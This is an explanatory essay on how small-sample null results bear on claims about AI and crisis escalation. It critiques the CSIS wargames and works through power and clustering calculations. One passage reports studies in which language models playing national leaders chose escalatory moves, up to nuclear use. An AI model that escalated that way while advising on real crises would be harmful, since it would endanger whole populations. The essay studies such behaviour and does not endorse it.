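# What small-sample null results can and cannot show about AI escalation risk

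## What a null result is, and how experiments on AI and escalation produce one

A party to an international crisis escalates when it moves to a more severe form of pressure or violence, up to the use of nuclear weapons. Since about 2023, researchers have run experiments to test whether artificial intelligence makes escalation more likely. Many are wargames, structured exercises in which players make decisions in a fictional crisis or conflict. Others are surveys built around a similar scenario. Researchers divide the participants into groups called arms, give each arm a different version of the scenario, and compare what the arms do.

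The comparison often produces a null result, meaning that the difference between the arms is not statistically significant. Some readers and researchers then conclude that AI does not raise the risk of escalation. For example, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran wargames with 29 players in 2023. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reported "no statistically significant difference" between the arms, and in the next sentence said that the balance of AI capabilities "did not alter" how players managed the crisis. Whether that conclusion follows depends on how large an effect the experiment could have detected, and small experiments can usually detect only very large ones.

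### Why AI might matter in a crisis

Scholars who expect AI to make crises more dangerous often begin with speed. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) sets out the argument that a government that fears losing a fast conventional war may prepare to launch nuclear weapons on the first warning of an attack, or give local commanders advance authority to fire. AI-assisted tracking of mobile missiles and submarines could add to the pressure, because their owner might use them rather than lose them. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgment, makes haste more dangerous. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely showed an American nuclear attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. A future officer who trusted the system more might report an attack. Scholars also worry about misread signals.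 Zatsepina (2026), writing about Russia, argues that AI brings speed, opacity and bias into nuclear decisions when nuclear powers already understand deterrence differently.

Others expect the same technology to make crises more stable. Recognizing a launch or a false alarm faster gives leaders more time to think before they respond. Depp and Scharre argued in War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) that AI, if properly implemented, could strengthen deterrence by improving early warning and making retaliatory forces more resilient. Better information about a rival may also reduce the uncertainty that feeds a crisis, a possibility that CSIS designed its wargames to examine. Horowitz adds that militaries and leaders have little reason to give a machine full control of nuclear weapons, because militaries want systems that work and leaders dislike limiting their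 own options.

Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office from 2022 to 2024, thinks it is too early in the integration of AI into nuclear forces for the evidence to decide between these views. Both may be right at different times. Users tend to overrate a new technology at first and rely on it too much, and Horowitz considers this the most dangerous period for stability. After accidents and disappointments, they may trust it too little and miss useful warnings. With experience, their expectations come closer to what the technology can do. Horowitz also expects states that doubt they could retaliate after a first strike to take more risks with AI than states that feel secure.

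If AI makes some players in an experiment more aggressive and others more cautious, the average difference between the groups with and without AI can be near zero even though AI changed how nearly every player behaved.

### A small wargame, worked through

Suppose a researcher invites twenty former officials to play a wargame about a naval standoff and randomly assigns ten to each of two rooms. Both rooms get the same briefing, except that the rival's early-warning system relies on AI in only one of them. Each player then picks a response on a ten-point scale, from 1 (a diplomatic protest) to 10 (a nuclear strike). The average response is 4.8 in the room that read about AI and 4.0 in the other.

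The gap is 0.8 rungs. Whether that is large depends on how much players in the same room differ from one another. The standard deviation (SD) measures this spread, and is roughly the typical distance between one player's choice and the room's average. If the SD is 2 rungs in both rooms, the gap is 0.8 divided by 2, or 0.4 SD units. Researchers use these units to compare games with different scales, such as a ten-rung ladder and a six-point scale.

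The null hypothesis is the assumption that the line about AI had no effect. If it is true, each player would have picked the same rung in either room, and the gap reflects only which players were assigned to which room. There are 184,756 ways to divide twenty players into two rooms of ten. With choices as spread out as these, roughly 38 percent of the divisions would produce a gap of 0.8 rungs or more in either direction. That share is the p-value, here 0.38. By convention, a result is statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so this one is null. The calculation assumes that AI makes no difference, so the 38 percent is not the probability that this assumption is true.

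A researcher can report an effect that does not exist (a false positive, or type I error) or miss one that does (a false negative, or type II error). The 5 percent threshold limits only the rate of false positives. The rate of false negatives depends on the size of the true effect and the number of players. A study's power is its probability of detecting an effect of a given size. In this game, the gap had to be about 1.9 rungs to count as significant, more than twice the gap the researcher saw. The 5 percent convention suits a field where false discoveries are the main worry, but when the question is whether a technology makes nuclear war more likely, missing a real effect may well be the more serious mistake.

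A confidence interval gives the reader much more than the p-value does. To get one, the researcher first works out how far the gap would typically wander by chance, a quantity called the standard error:

2 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.89 rungs

With twenty players, the 95 percent confidence interval extends 2.10 standard errors to each side of the observed gap. That gives 0.8 ± 1.9 rungs, or from 1.1 rungs lower with AI to 2.7 rungs higher. The 5 percent test would reject any effect outside this range and none inside it. The result is null because the range includes zero, but the range also includes an increase of two and a half rungs. Effects near the middle fit the data better than effects near the ends, but the upper end still matters because the ladder ends in nuclear war.

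### Three statements that are easy to confuse

The researcher can truthfully write "we detected no difference", which describes only the result of the experiment. Claiming that the difference is too small to matter would require deciding, before anyone sees the data, how small is too small, and then getting an interval narrow enough to exclude any larger difference. The small game meets neither requirement. No experiment with a finite number of players can establish that there is no difference, because that would mean showing that the effect is exactly zero.

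Suppose the same game had 2,000 players and produced a gap of 0.05 rungs, with a p-value of 0.58 and an interval from about 0.1 rungs lower to 0.2 rungs higher. If a defence ministry had said beforehand that it would worry about a shift of half a rung or more, the large game would rule out such a shift, while the small game would not come close to doing so. Yet both results are null, and a reader who learns only that p was above 0.05 cannot tell them apart.

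Medical researchers faced this problem long before wargamers did. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, published in the *British Medical Journal*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling trials without a significant result "negative". One of their examples was a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which left them a 5 percent chance of a significant result if the difference they were looking for was real. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. Altman and Bland also described 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five had found a significant effect, so doctors were slow to see the drugs' value. An analysis of all the trials together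 showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22 percent.

Null results can still be informative under the note's reasoning. Burton, writing for Cochrane UK, which promotes systematic reviews of medical evidence, describes the ordinary case in which reviewers find no detectable difference in a large body of evidence covering many patients. They properly conclude that any effect is trivially small because they have so much data.

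Altman and Bland worried more about hazards than about cures. A doctor can reasonably decline a new treatment until someone shows that it works, but Altman and Bland doubted that a lack of evidence justifies inaction when public health is at stake. One of their examples was the possible spread of BSE, the cattle disease, to people. Officials could say at the time that there was no clear evidence of this, but seven months later the British government announced a probable link between BSE and a new fatal brain disease in humans. AI in a crisis is more like these hazards than like a new drug, because the people who would suffer from a mistaken "no effect" are not the ones who ran the study.

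### How researchers run the experiments

In one kind of experiment, people play a wargame and learn from their briefing about AI systems that they or their rival have. Rautenbach (2025) explains in *Play to prevent* that designers of experimental wargames simplify the rules so that they can vary one thing, such as the presence of AI advice, and play the game dozens or even hundreds of times. The simpler rules make the games less realistic. In the International Crisis War Game, discussed in *Wargames as Data* (2023), players form a national security cabinet for three hours and face an adversary whose moves the designers wrote in advance, so the players' choices have limited effect on what happens.

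For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts and put them into 48 teams to play the American side in a crisis near Taiwan. Each team had a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied whether the weapon was accurate and whether its crew was well trained. In the second move, the weapon caused Chinese casualties by mistake, and the teams faced a China that either sought to escalate or wanted to keep the status quo. The summary table lists "No Effect" for accuracy and for training, and "Effect" for China's posture. Because every team had the weapon, the experiment compared a good AI weapon with a poor one and cannot show whether having an AI weapon influences escalation. The players also responded as teams, so there were 48 sets of decisions rather than 214.

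Such experiments are expensive, and small samples are common. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory write that most of the self-described analytic wargames they have reviewed did not adequately quantify statistical significance or run enough control games. They attribute this to real limits on resources.

Survey experiments reach more people because each respondent only has to read a scenario and answer questions. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, asked 800 British citizens to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had threatened a nuclear strike if NATO used missiles or aircraft against its forces there. In one arm Vladimir Putin would make the final decision, and in another a computer would launch automatically. Respondents in the automated arm put the chance of nuclear use about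 12 percentage points higher, a significant difference. When 117 British members of parliament read both versions of a similar scenario, their average estimate of that chance was about 39 percent for each, which is a null result. But the same MPs were about nine points less willing to cross Putin's red line when the threat was automated, a significant difference. So a single sample can produce a null result on one question and an effect on another. A survey also records what people believe or would support after reading a page of text, not what they would do several days into a crisis.

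In the remaining kind of experiment, large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) choose the moves. Rivera and colleagues ran an early one with five off-the-shelf models and reported, in Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), that all five showed some form of escalation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play opposing leaders of nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, the models chose from verbal descriptions of actions that ranged from surrender to thermonuclear launch. League and Dawson's models, by contrast, found a way out of two versions of a border crisis. The models used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson gave one side the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its terms. They ran each version only a few times, and they say they cannot tell which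 feature of their design made the difference.

Researchers disagree about what these games measure. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, hold that they produce data on language models and not on the human behaviour that drives a conflict. League and Dawson agree that the games show far more about models than about people, but think the models are worth studying in their own right because governments are increasingly likely to take their advice. On either view, researchers should be careful about applying a null result from a language model to human leaders. Lamparth and colleagues also had language models simulate teams in their Taiwan game, and found no significant difference in the simulated teams' behaviour even when they described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. Pacifists and sociopaths would probably handle a real crisis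 differently, so the likelier explanation is the one Lamparth and colleagues give, that the simulations could not account for the players' characteristics.

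## The 2023 CSIS wargames: 29 players and a finding of no effect

Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias ran the CSIS wargames because they thought the case against AI in crises rested on very little evidence. Scholars had warned of "flash wars", in which automated systems on two sides react to each other faster than people can intervene, and of planners who act on recommendations they do not understand. In their study, the three researchers objected that these warnings came from literature reviews, imagined scenarios and games meant to illustrate a problem, and that nobody had tested them. They also thought the warnings neglected the possibility that algorithms could calm a crisis by reducing uncertainty about a rival.

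The complaint about untested warnings was fair and still is. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) lists ways AI could help or harm deterrence. For example, handing a decision to a machine may make a threat more believable, but also makes it harder to assure a rival that the threat can be called off. Lonergan describes testing such propositions as a next step for the field. But an untested warning may be correct, and an experiment counts against it only if the danger could have shown up in that experiment.

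### The scenario and the two arms

The 29 players each had at least ten years of experience in national security. They played the leaders of Green State, a nuclear power with a treaty commitment to defend a small neighbour, Orange State. Orange had a maritime dispute with Purple State, another nuclear power. Green and Purple could each retaliate after a nuclear first strike. CSIS invented the countries so that players would rely less on their opinions of real ones such as China.

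As in the International Crisis War Game, the designers wrote the adversary's moves in advance, so Purple escalated in every round whatever the players did. Wargamers call this a 1.5-sided game. All the players face the same provocations, which makes their choices easier to compare.

CSIS randomly assigned the players to two arms, and each group went to its own room with a facilitator. The briefing packets were identical except for the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. In the known-AI arm, players learned how Purple's AI capabilities compared with Green's. In the unknown-AI arm, players knew that Purple had AI but not how far Purple had built it into its decision-making.

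In the first round, each player responded to the growing crisis by choosing three options from a menu of 24. The menu had six diplomatic, six informational, six military and six economic options, ranked by severity from level 1 to level 6.

The second round began with Purple firing about 40 cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange. Half got through, killing as many as 20 Orange personnel and four Green military advisers. Each player then chose a military response and a part of Purple's "battle network" to attack. A battle network is the linked system a military uses to find and strike targets. CSIS divided it into five layers: sensing, communicating, processing, decision and effectors (the weapons themselves).

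By the third round, the fighting had spread. Purple attacked Orange's leadership and critical infrastructure, as well as Green's intelligence satellites, early-warning radars and bomber airfields. It threatened to use nuclear weapons if Green struck again, and the players had to respond once more.

The players also rated the risk that their response would lead to nuclear escalation. A rating of 1 meant no risk, 2 a limited conventional clash, 3 conventional strikes on nuclear forces, 4 a limited nuclear attack, 5 a large nuclear attack on nuclear forces and 6 a large nuclear attack on civilians. These labels describe how severe the escalation would be, although CSIS described the numbers as showing how likely it was. A player who saw a 2 percent chance of a limited nuclear attack and one who saw a 40 percent chance could both have answered 4. If uncertainty about Purple's AI had made a nuclear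 strike seem more likely without changing the kind of strike players had in mind, the ratings might not have changed.

### Six comparisons, one of them significant

CSIS described six comparisons between the arms:

| Round | Outcome | Difference between arms | Pattern in the choices or discussions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruments chosen (diplomatic, informational, military, economic) | Not significant | Both arms mixed instruments; the unknown-AI arm favoured more diplomatic outreach |
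| 1 | Severity of the options, levels 1 to 6 | Not significant | More level 1 choices in the known-AI arm, more level 3 choices in the unknown-AI arm |
| 2 and 3 | Layer of the battle network to attack | Not significant | The known-AI arm leaned towards the decision layer, the unknown-AI arm towards weapons |
| 2 | Nuclear risk rating | Not significant | Both arms expected limited conventional retaliation |
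| 3 | Nuclear risk rating | Not significant | Both arms expected conventional strikes on nuclear forces; the known-AI arm voiced more concern about a limited nuclear strike |
| 3 | Military response | Significant | Limited strikes in the known-AI arm, a more aggressive conventional response in the unknown-AI arm |

The text of the study's web edition does not name the statistical tests or give p-values, average scores or confidence intervals, so its readers cannot tell how large a difference the data do not rule out. With 29 players, that difference could be large.

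Some of the descriptions are also hard to reconcile. CSIS reported that no player relied on a single instrument of power, but also that over 60 percent of players in each arm chose multiple instruments. The first statement implies that every player chose more than one, so the 60 percent must refer to something CSIS did not define. CSIS also wrote that players in the known-AI arm preferred to attack the processing and decision layers, but then that they wanted to limit attacks on the processing layer because it consists of large data centres that often share sites with civilian energy and telecommunications infrastructure.

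Although the difference in targeting between the arms was not significant, CSIS used the players' reasons for their choices as grounds for rethinking how militaries select targets. Players who did not know how Purple used AI wanted to destroy weapons that could retaliate, while players who did know discussed confusing the systems that advised Purple's leaders, to slow the crisis down. These discussions may well be a good source of ideas. But CSIS treated the lack of significance on instruments and severity as evidence that AI had no effect, then drew a lesson about targeting from a difference that was also not significant. If the small sample could have hidden a real difference in targeting, it could have hidden one in severity too.

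In the only significant comparison, the players who knew less about Purple's AI escalated further. When Purple attacked across the region in round three, players in the known-AI arm chose limited strikes on Purple's military and tried to preserve a way out of the war. Players in the unknown-AI arm argued for "escalating to de-escalate", which meant hitting Purple hard enough with conventional weapons to end the fighting. CSIS suggested that this could be a new form of inadvertent escalation, in which a state tests a rival's capabilities because it has no other way to learn about them.

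This result appears in the study's opening summary, as a warning that gaps in intelligence about a rival's algorithms make escalation more likely once conventional fighting has begun. But it is not among the "two major findings" in the introduction. The first is that varying levels of AI capability had no observable effect on strategy, and the second concerns the targeting of battle networks. Readers who remember only that AI had no effect will miss the escalation result, which points the other way.

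The significant result needs as much caution as the null ones. If the briefing about AI had no effect on anything, and the six tests were independent, the chance that at least one would come out significant anyway is

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26

or about one in four. The simplest correction divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, so that a single result needs a p-value below about 0.008. Without the p-value, a reader cannot tell whether the round-three difference would pass. CSIS also described no matching comparison of the military responses in round two, which could have shown whether the same gap had opened earlier.

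### The uneven severity choices

The severity of first responses differed noticeably between the arms, although the difference was not statistically significant. Players in the known-AI arm picked level 1, the mildest, ten times, compared with four times in the unknown-AI arm. They picked level 3 14 times (36 percent of their choices), compared with 23 times (60 percent) in the unknown-AI arm. CSIS interpreted this as two ways of managing the crisis: players who knew about Purple's AI expected it to pick up weak signals, so they could send them, while players who did not know used stronger signals to probe what Purple could do.

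CSIS also wrote that average severity did not differ between the arms, and both statements can be true. A level 1 choice is two levels below level 3, so ten of them lower the known-AI arm's total by 20 levels, compared with 8 in the other arm. If the averages were about equal, players in the known-AI arm must have chosen more severe options in the rest of their picks, and a test of averages would miss this kind of change in behaviour.

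Whether chance could explain the level 3 gap depends partly on how many choices each arm made. The percentages imply about 39 in the known-AI arm, where 14 choices were 36 percent of the total, and about 38 in the unknown-AI arm, where 23 were 60 percent. Together that is about 77 choices, or about 26 players at three choices each. But 29 players should have made 87 choices, and the web edition does not account for the missing ten.

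An ordinary chi-squared test, which compares counts between groups, gives a p-value of about 0.03 for level 3, or 0.05 with the usual correction for small numbers. That would put the gap right at the conventional threshold. However, the test assumes that all 77 choices were independent, and they came in sets of three from people who had talked to one another. Statisticians call such dependence clustering. Suppose that two choices by the same player have a correlation of 0.3. Three choices then carry only as much information as

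3 / (1 + 2 × 0.3) ≈ 1.9

independent ones, and the p-value rises to about 0.09. If the players in a room persuaded one another, it would rise further. It could also fall, because a player who deliberately combined mild options with strong ones would make the choices less alike than chance would.

The level 3 gap also stands out partly because it is the largest of six, and the largest of several gaps will usually stand out even when all of them are due to chance. So the counts do not establish that the arms followed different strategies. They are also weak evidence for CSIS's statement that the balance of AI capabilities did not alter how players managed the crisis. CSIS drew a more cautious conclusion from them elsewhere, writing that knowledge about a rival's AI could change how crises escalate in future.

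### Both arms faced a rival with AI

The larger problem is the design, which more players would not have fixed. Purple, the rival, had AI in both arms, and the arms differed in what the players knew about it. CSIS reasoned that if AI were inherently prone to escalation, there would be a significant difference between the arms. With enough players, that would have followed if Purple had had AI in just one arm.

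Suppose players would choose options with an average severity of 2.5 against a rival without AI and 3.5 against a rival with AI, whether or not they knew how the rival used it. Both CSIS arms would average 3.5, so the expected difference between them would be zero even though AI had raised severity by one level. With 2,900 players, the researchers would have measured that zero very precisely but still learned nothing about the increase AI caused.

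The study's wording obscures this, because CSIS wrote of "varying levels of AI/ML capabilities" ("ML" is machine learning) and of the "balance" of those capabilities, as if one group had faced a more advanced rival than the other. CSIS correctly stated in its description of the design that the arms varied whether the capability was known. It added in the targeting results that capabilities in the known-AI arm were also balanced, meaning that Purple was roughly Green's equal. Players in the unknown-AI arm may have imagined a Purple that was ahead or behind. So even the round-three difference could reflect either uncertainty or a guess that Purple was stronger.

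No AI operated in the game. The players had no AI adviser to trust too much, and Purple's moves came from the script. In both rooms, players worried that Purple's automated warning systems might mistake extra surveillance for preparation for an attack, but they favoured sending it anyway. In a real crisis this could have been a serious mistake or a sensible precaution, but it could not be a mistake in the game because Purple had no warning system to misread it.

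The same limitation affects CSIS's argument about the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make its rival feel less safe, and the rival arms itself in response, making the first state feel less safe in turn. CSIS argued that if AI set off this process, players would have chosen more severe options, and that they had not. But the process needs two sides that react to each other. The experiment could show how Green's players responded to Purple, but not whether Purple would have responded to their precautions with its own.

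CSIS nevertheless concluded that "AI/ML does not pose risks on its own." The preceding sentence narrows this to the claim that the danger probably lies more in how people interact with algorithms during a crisis than in using machine learning to analyse information. That view is reasonable, but the games provide no evidence for either part of it, because nobody in them interacted with an algorithm or used one to analyse anything. The study ends by describing AI as just as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it, but null results do not show that the two are equally likely.

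In September 2023, a few months after the games, Jensen testified to the US Senate's intelligence committee. The testimony, *Addressing the National Security Implications of AI*, asked senators to imagine the Cuban Missile Crisis in 2030 with AI in use on all sides. Jensen expected that there would be pressure to speed up when it would be wiser to slow down, and that models would struggle because crises are unlike the ordinary events in their data. The result could be "escalation and chaos". This does not contradict the wargames, because they did not include AI on any side.

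The arms can address whether uncertainty about a rival's technology changes behaviour, which is a worthwhile question. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer studied a version of it in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, using a wargame about cyber and nuclear weapons with 580 players. Their competing hypotheses were that uncertainty about a technology might lead states to strike first or might make them more careful. Certainty could also be dangerous if a state that trusts its technology feels able to target its rival's nuclear forces. The CSIS games contain hints of both effects of uncertainty. Players who did not know how Purple used AI put more effort into diplomacy in round one and struck harder in round three. If uncertainty encourages caution before fighting starts and aggression afterwards, a single answer to whether it causes escalation would be misleading.

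### The limits CSIS acknowledged

Jensen, Atalan and Macias noted that they had few observations and that differences in the players' age, gender and type of experience could have distorted the results. Random assignment protects against this on average, but not reliably in a group of 29. Suppose ten of the players were career military officers and the arms had 15 and 14 members. Chance alone would put at least seven officers in the same arm about a quarter of the time. If officers favour stronger military responses, such a split could create a difference between the arms or hide one.

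The researchers also wrote that experts tend to get things wrong and may not notice change. They wanted future games to include members of the public and more players from outside the United States. Long experience may be especially unhelpful here, because people who learned crisis management before AI arrived might handle a crisis as they always have, even if a generation trained with AI would handle it differently.

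CSIS's most important suggestion was to add more arms, including one with no AI capability and one with greater capability. CSIS presented these arms as a way to extend the findings, but the main conclusion already required the comparison they would supply. Without them, the games could not show whether AI makes escalation more likely. League and Dawson found a similar problem, too few control games, in most of the analytic wargames they reviewed.

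Jensen had previously used a design with the kind of comparison group that the 2023 wargames lacked. For the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019), Jensen and Brandon Valeriano surveyed 1,000 adults each in the United States, Russia and Israel about an earlier crisis between Green and Purple. The scenarios varied whether a cyber incident had started the crisis and whether respondents could use cyber operations in reply, so Jensen and Valeriano could compare people who had cyber options with people who did not. They concluded that cyber operations offer a way out of a crisis and do not push states towards military force.

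In a critique published by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the US government, Michael Fischerkeller called the claims about calming a crisis "extrapolations rather than direct findings", because even that research was not designed to test whether cyber operations have that effect during a militarised crisis. Fischerkeller (2021), in *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, also pointed to wargames at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016, in which 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders took part. In five of the six games, the players launched cyberattacks only after they had used conventional weapons. They told the organisers that they held back because a cyberattack might lead to nuclear war.

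## Statistical power: how large an effect a small experiment can detect

The web edition of the CSIS study gives no confidence intervals, but a reader can estimate the smallest effect the games could have detected, which depends mostly on the number of players. The same short calculation works for any experiment that compares two arms.

### The minimum detectable effect

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study would detect with a stated power, usually 80 percent. To find it, imagine running the same experiment many times, each time with new players. The gap between the arms would vary around the true effect, typically by about one standard error:

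standard error = SD × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of players in the two arms. By the 5 percent convention, a gap is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of the repetitions would produce a larger gap and half a smaller one, so the power would be only 50 percent. To reach 80 percent, the true effect has to be far enough above the threshold that only a fifth of the repetitions miss it. In a normal distribution (the bell curve), a fifth of the values lie more than 0.84 standard deviations below the average. So the true effect must exceed the threshold by 0.84 standard errors, which gives

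minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × SD × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) uses the same figure of 2.8 standard errors. It also reports that power falls to 17 percent when the true effect is one standard error and to 10 percent when it is 0.65 standard errors.

CSIS did not state how its 29 players divided between the arms. The most even split, 14 and 15, gives the most power:

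2.80 × SD × √(1/14 + 1/15) ≈ 1.04 SD

Even this figure is slightly optimistic, because the formula treats the SD as known when researchers have to estimate it from the same few players. Allowing for that raises the figure to about 1.08. If only 26 players entered the first-round comparison of severity, as the published counts suggest, the formula gives 1.10.

For a yes/no outcome, such as whether a player orders a strike, the SD depends on how common a "yes" is. When about half the players say yes, it is 0.5, or 50 percentage points. The minimum detectable effect is then about 52 points. AI would have to raise the share of players ordering a strike from about one in four to three in four before a game of this size could be expected to notice. (Outcomes that almost never happen need different methods.)

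The table shows how many players an experiment needs to detect smaller effects. It also converts those effects to points on a six-point risk scale like the one CSIS used. The conversion assumes a standard deviation of one point, which means about two thirds of players give ratings within a point of the average.

| True effect | What it could look like on a six-point scale | Players per arm for 80% power | Power with arms of 14 and 15 |
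|---|---|---|---|
| 1 SD | Every player's rating rises by one level | 16 | About 75% |
| 0.5 SD | Half the players' ratings rise by one level | 63 | About 25% |
| 0.2 SD | One player in five gives a rating one level higher | 393 | About 8% |

An exact calculation adds about one player to each arm.

Many people would consider the effect in the middle row serious. It would occur, for example, if information about a rival's AI moved half of a national security cabinet from expecting a limited conventional clash (2 on the CSIS scale) to expecting conventional strikes on nuclear forces (3). A game with 29 players would miss an effect of that size about three times out of four.

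The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of players, so halving the minimum detectable effect takes four times as many players. CSIS had 29 players and would have needed about 126 to detect an effect of half a standard deviation. Recruiting that many people with ten years of experience in national security would be much harder.

Researchers can gain some power by testing for a change in only one direction. Lenth (2001), in *Guidelines for effective sample size determination*, describes a planned trial of a blood-pressure treatment whose designers want to detect a drop of 15 mm Hg. Similar experiments had shown an SD of about 20 mm Hg, which makes the effect 0.75 SD. An ordinary two-sided test would need about 28 patients per arm for 80 percent power, but a one-sided test for a drop would need about 22. In a game with arms of 14 and 15, a one-sided test for more escalation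 lowers the minimum detectable effect from 1.04 SD to about 0.92 SD. However, a researcher who uses this test can't report that AI calmed the players, however large the difference. The designers in Lenth's example could also estimate the SD from a body of earlier experiments, which most wargames lack.

A larger gain comes from having each player respond to both versions of the scenario, as the British MPs did in Schwartz and Horowitz's survey. Each player's two answers are then compared with each other, so a general tendency to be hawkish or cautious cancels out. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.5, 29 players who see both versions give as much precision as 116 players split between two arms. This is easy to do in a survey but much harder in a wargame with a scripted adversary, because a player who has been through the crisis once knows what the adversary will do next. Players who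 see both versions may also guess what the researchers are testing and change their answers to fit.

### No single number for power

A statistical test has a different power for every effect size. Lengersdorff and Lamm therefore argue in *Powerful Myths*, published by the Association for Psychological Science, that calling a small study "underpowered", as critics often do, means little until the critic says which effects would be interesting and realistic. A game with groups of 14 and 15 players has good power to detect an effect of 1.5 SD. If there were reason to think that AI changes crisis behaviour that much, a null result from such a game would be surprising and worth taking seriously.

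There is little evidence about how large the effect should be. One of the few relevant numbers comes from Schwartz and Horowitz, whose British respondents put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when a computer would launch automatically. That treatment removed people from the launch decision entirely, so it was much stronger than telling players that a rival has AI somewhere in its military. Even if AI raised the share of players choosing a military strike by the same 12 points, from 44 to 56 percent, an experiment would need about 270 players in each arm to have 80 percent power. With arms of 14 and 15, the power would be about 10 percent.

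Statisticians disagree about which effect size to use in power calculations. Gelman and Carlin recommend a realistic estimate based on the wider literature. They warn against using the smallest effect that would matter in practice, because the true effect may well be smaller, and the study would then be too small to detect it. Lakens and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* (2025) that this is not a problem, because researchers should not be trying to detect effects too small to matter.

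The view of Lakens and colleagues seems better for judging a claim that AI is safe in a crisis. A reader of a null result wants to know whether the study could have missed an effect large enough to be dangerous, and a realistic guess at the true effect does not answer that. Gelman and Carlin's advice is useful when a study reports a significant effect and the reader needs to know whether the estimate is believable.

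### When players share a room

The formula so far assumes that players decide independently, but in most wargames they influence each other by discussing the crisis first. One persuasive former general can move a whole room towards a strike, while another room with the same briefing but no general may settle on sanctions. Players may also respond to the facilitator, or to an early remark that frames the discussion.

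This is clustering, which also arose with the three choices that each CSIS player made in round one. Its cost depends on the number of players in a room, m, and on the correlation between the decisions of players in the same room, ρ (the Greek letter rho). At ρ = 0, sharing a room makes no difference. At ρ = 1, everyone in a room gives the same answer, and the researcher learns nothing from the second player that the first had not already revealed. For values in between, the variance of each arm's average grows by a factor called the design effect:

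design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of players by the design effect gives the number of independent players who would provide the same information. The minimum detectable effect grows by a factor equal to the square root of the design effect.

CSIS ran two exercises and put each arm in its own room, but did not state the total number of rooms. Assume that there were four, one for each arm in each exercise, with about seven players apiece. If ρ is 0.1, a fairly weak correlation, the design effect is

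1 + (7 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.6

The 29 players then provide about as much information as 18 independent players, and the minimum detectable effect rises from 1.04 SD to about 1.3 SD. If ρ is 0.3, they provide about as much as ten, and the minimum detectable effect rises to about 1.7 SD. Nobody outside CSIS can say which value of ρ is closer to the true one, because estimating it requires each player's responses and room assignment.

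The smallest detectable effect is larger than these figures suggest. A researcher who allows for differences between rooms has to estimate how much rooms with the same briefing differ, and two rooms per arm provide very little data for that estimate. A test that compares the four room averages needs a true effect of about 5.7 standard errors to reach 80 percent power, instead of 2.8. With ρ at 0.1, that is about 2.7 SD. On a six-point scale with an SD of one point, AI would have to raise the average rating by nearly three levels.

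With only one room per arm, no calculation could show whether a difference between the two rooms came from the briefing about AI or from the general who happened to be in one of them. A finding of no difference would be just as ambiguous, because the two influences might have cancelled out. The researchers would need more rooms, since adding people to each room would not solve this problem.

Clustering also matters for the Taiwan wargame that Lamparth and colleagues ran. If its 214 experts had decided independently, two arms of 107 could have detected an effect as small as 0.38 SD. But they decided in 48 teams. If half the teams had the accurate weapon and half the inaccurate one, the comparison was between two groups of 24 teams, and the minimum detectable effect was about 0.8 SD, with the SD measured across teams. For a yes/no action that about half the teams choose, this is a difference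 of about 40 percentage points. The "No Effect" entries for the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training are therefore compatible with large effects, even though this is one of the biggest experimental wargames on AI.

### Why power calculated from the result adds nothing

Some researchers who get a null result then calculate their study's "observed power", which is how likely the study was to find a significant effect if the true effect equals the difference they observed. They reason that if observed power was high and the result was still null, there is probably no effect.

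Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, showed why calculating observed power cannot strengthen a null result. Observed power depends only on the p-value, so it adds no information. A result that just reaches p = 0.05 has an observed power of about 50 percent, and in ordinary tests a larger p-value always means a lower observed power. Researchers therefore do not get the combination they hope for, a clearly null result with high observed power. Hoenig and Heisey found articles in 19 scientific journals that recommended power calculations after the experiment, and two of the journals requested them as policy.

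The two imaginary games about a naval standoff show how misleading observed power can be. The game with 2,000 players would almost certainly have detected a shift of half a rung, while the game with 20 players would have needed a shift of at least 2.5 rungs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Yet observed power was lower for the larger game, at about 9 percent (p = 0.58), than for the smaller one, at about 14 percent (p = 0.38).

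Hoenig and Heisey also criticise a subtler practice, and their objection applies to careless uses of the minimum detectable effect. The CSIS games could detect an effect of 1.04 SD with 80 percent power, but a non-significant result would not by itself show that the true effect is below 1.04 SD. If the known-AI and unknown-AI arms differed by 0.6 SD, the difference would not be significant with 29 players, and the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.16 to 1.36 SD, which includes effects well above 1.04. If the observed difference were zero, the interval would stop at about 0.76 SD, ruling out an effect of 1.04. The minimum detectable effect is the same in both cases because it depends on the design and not on the observed difference.

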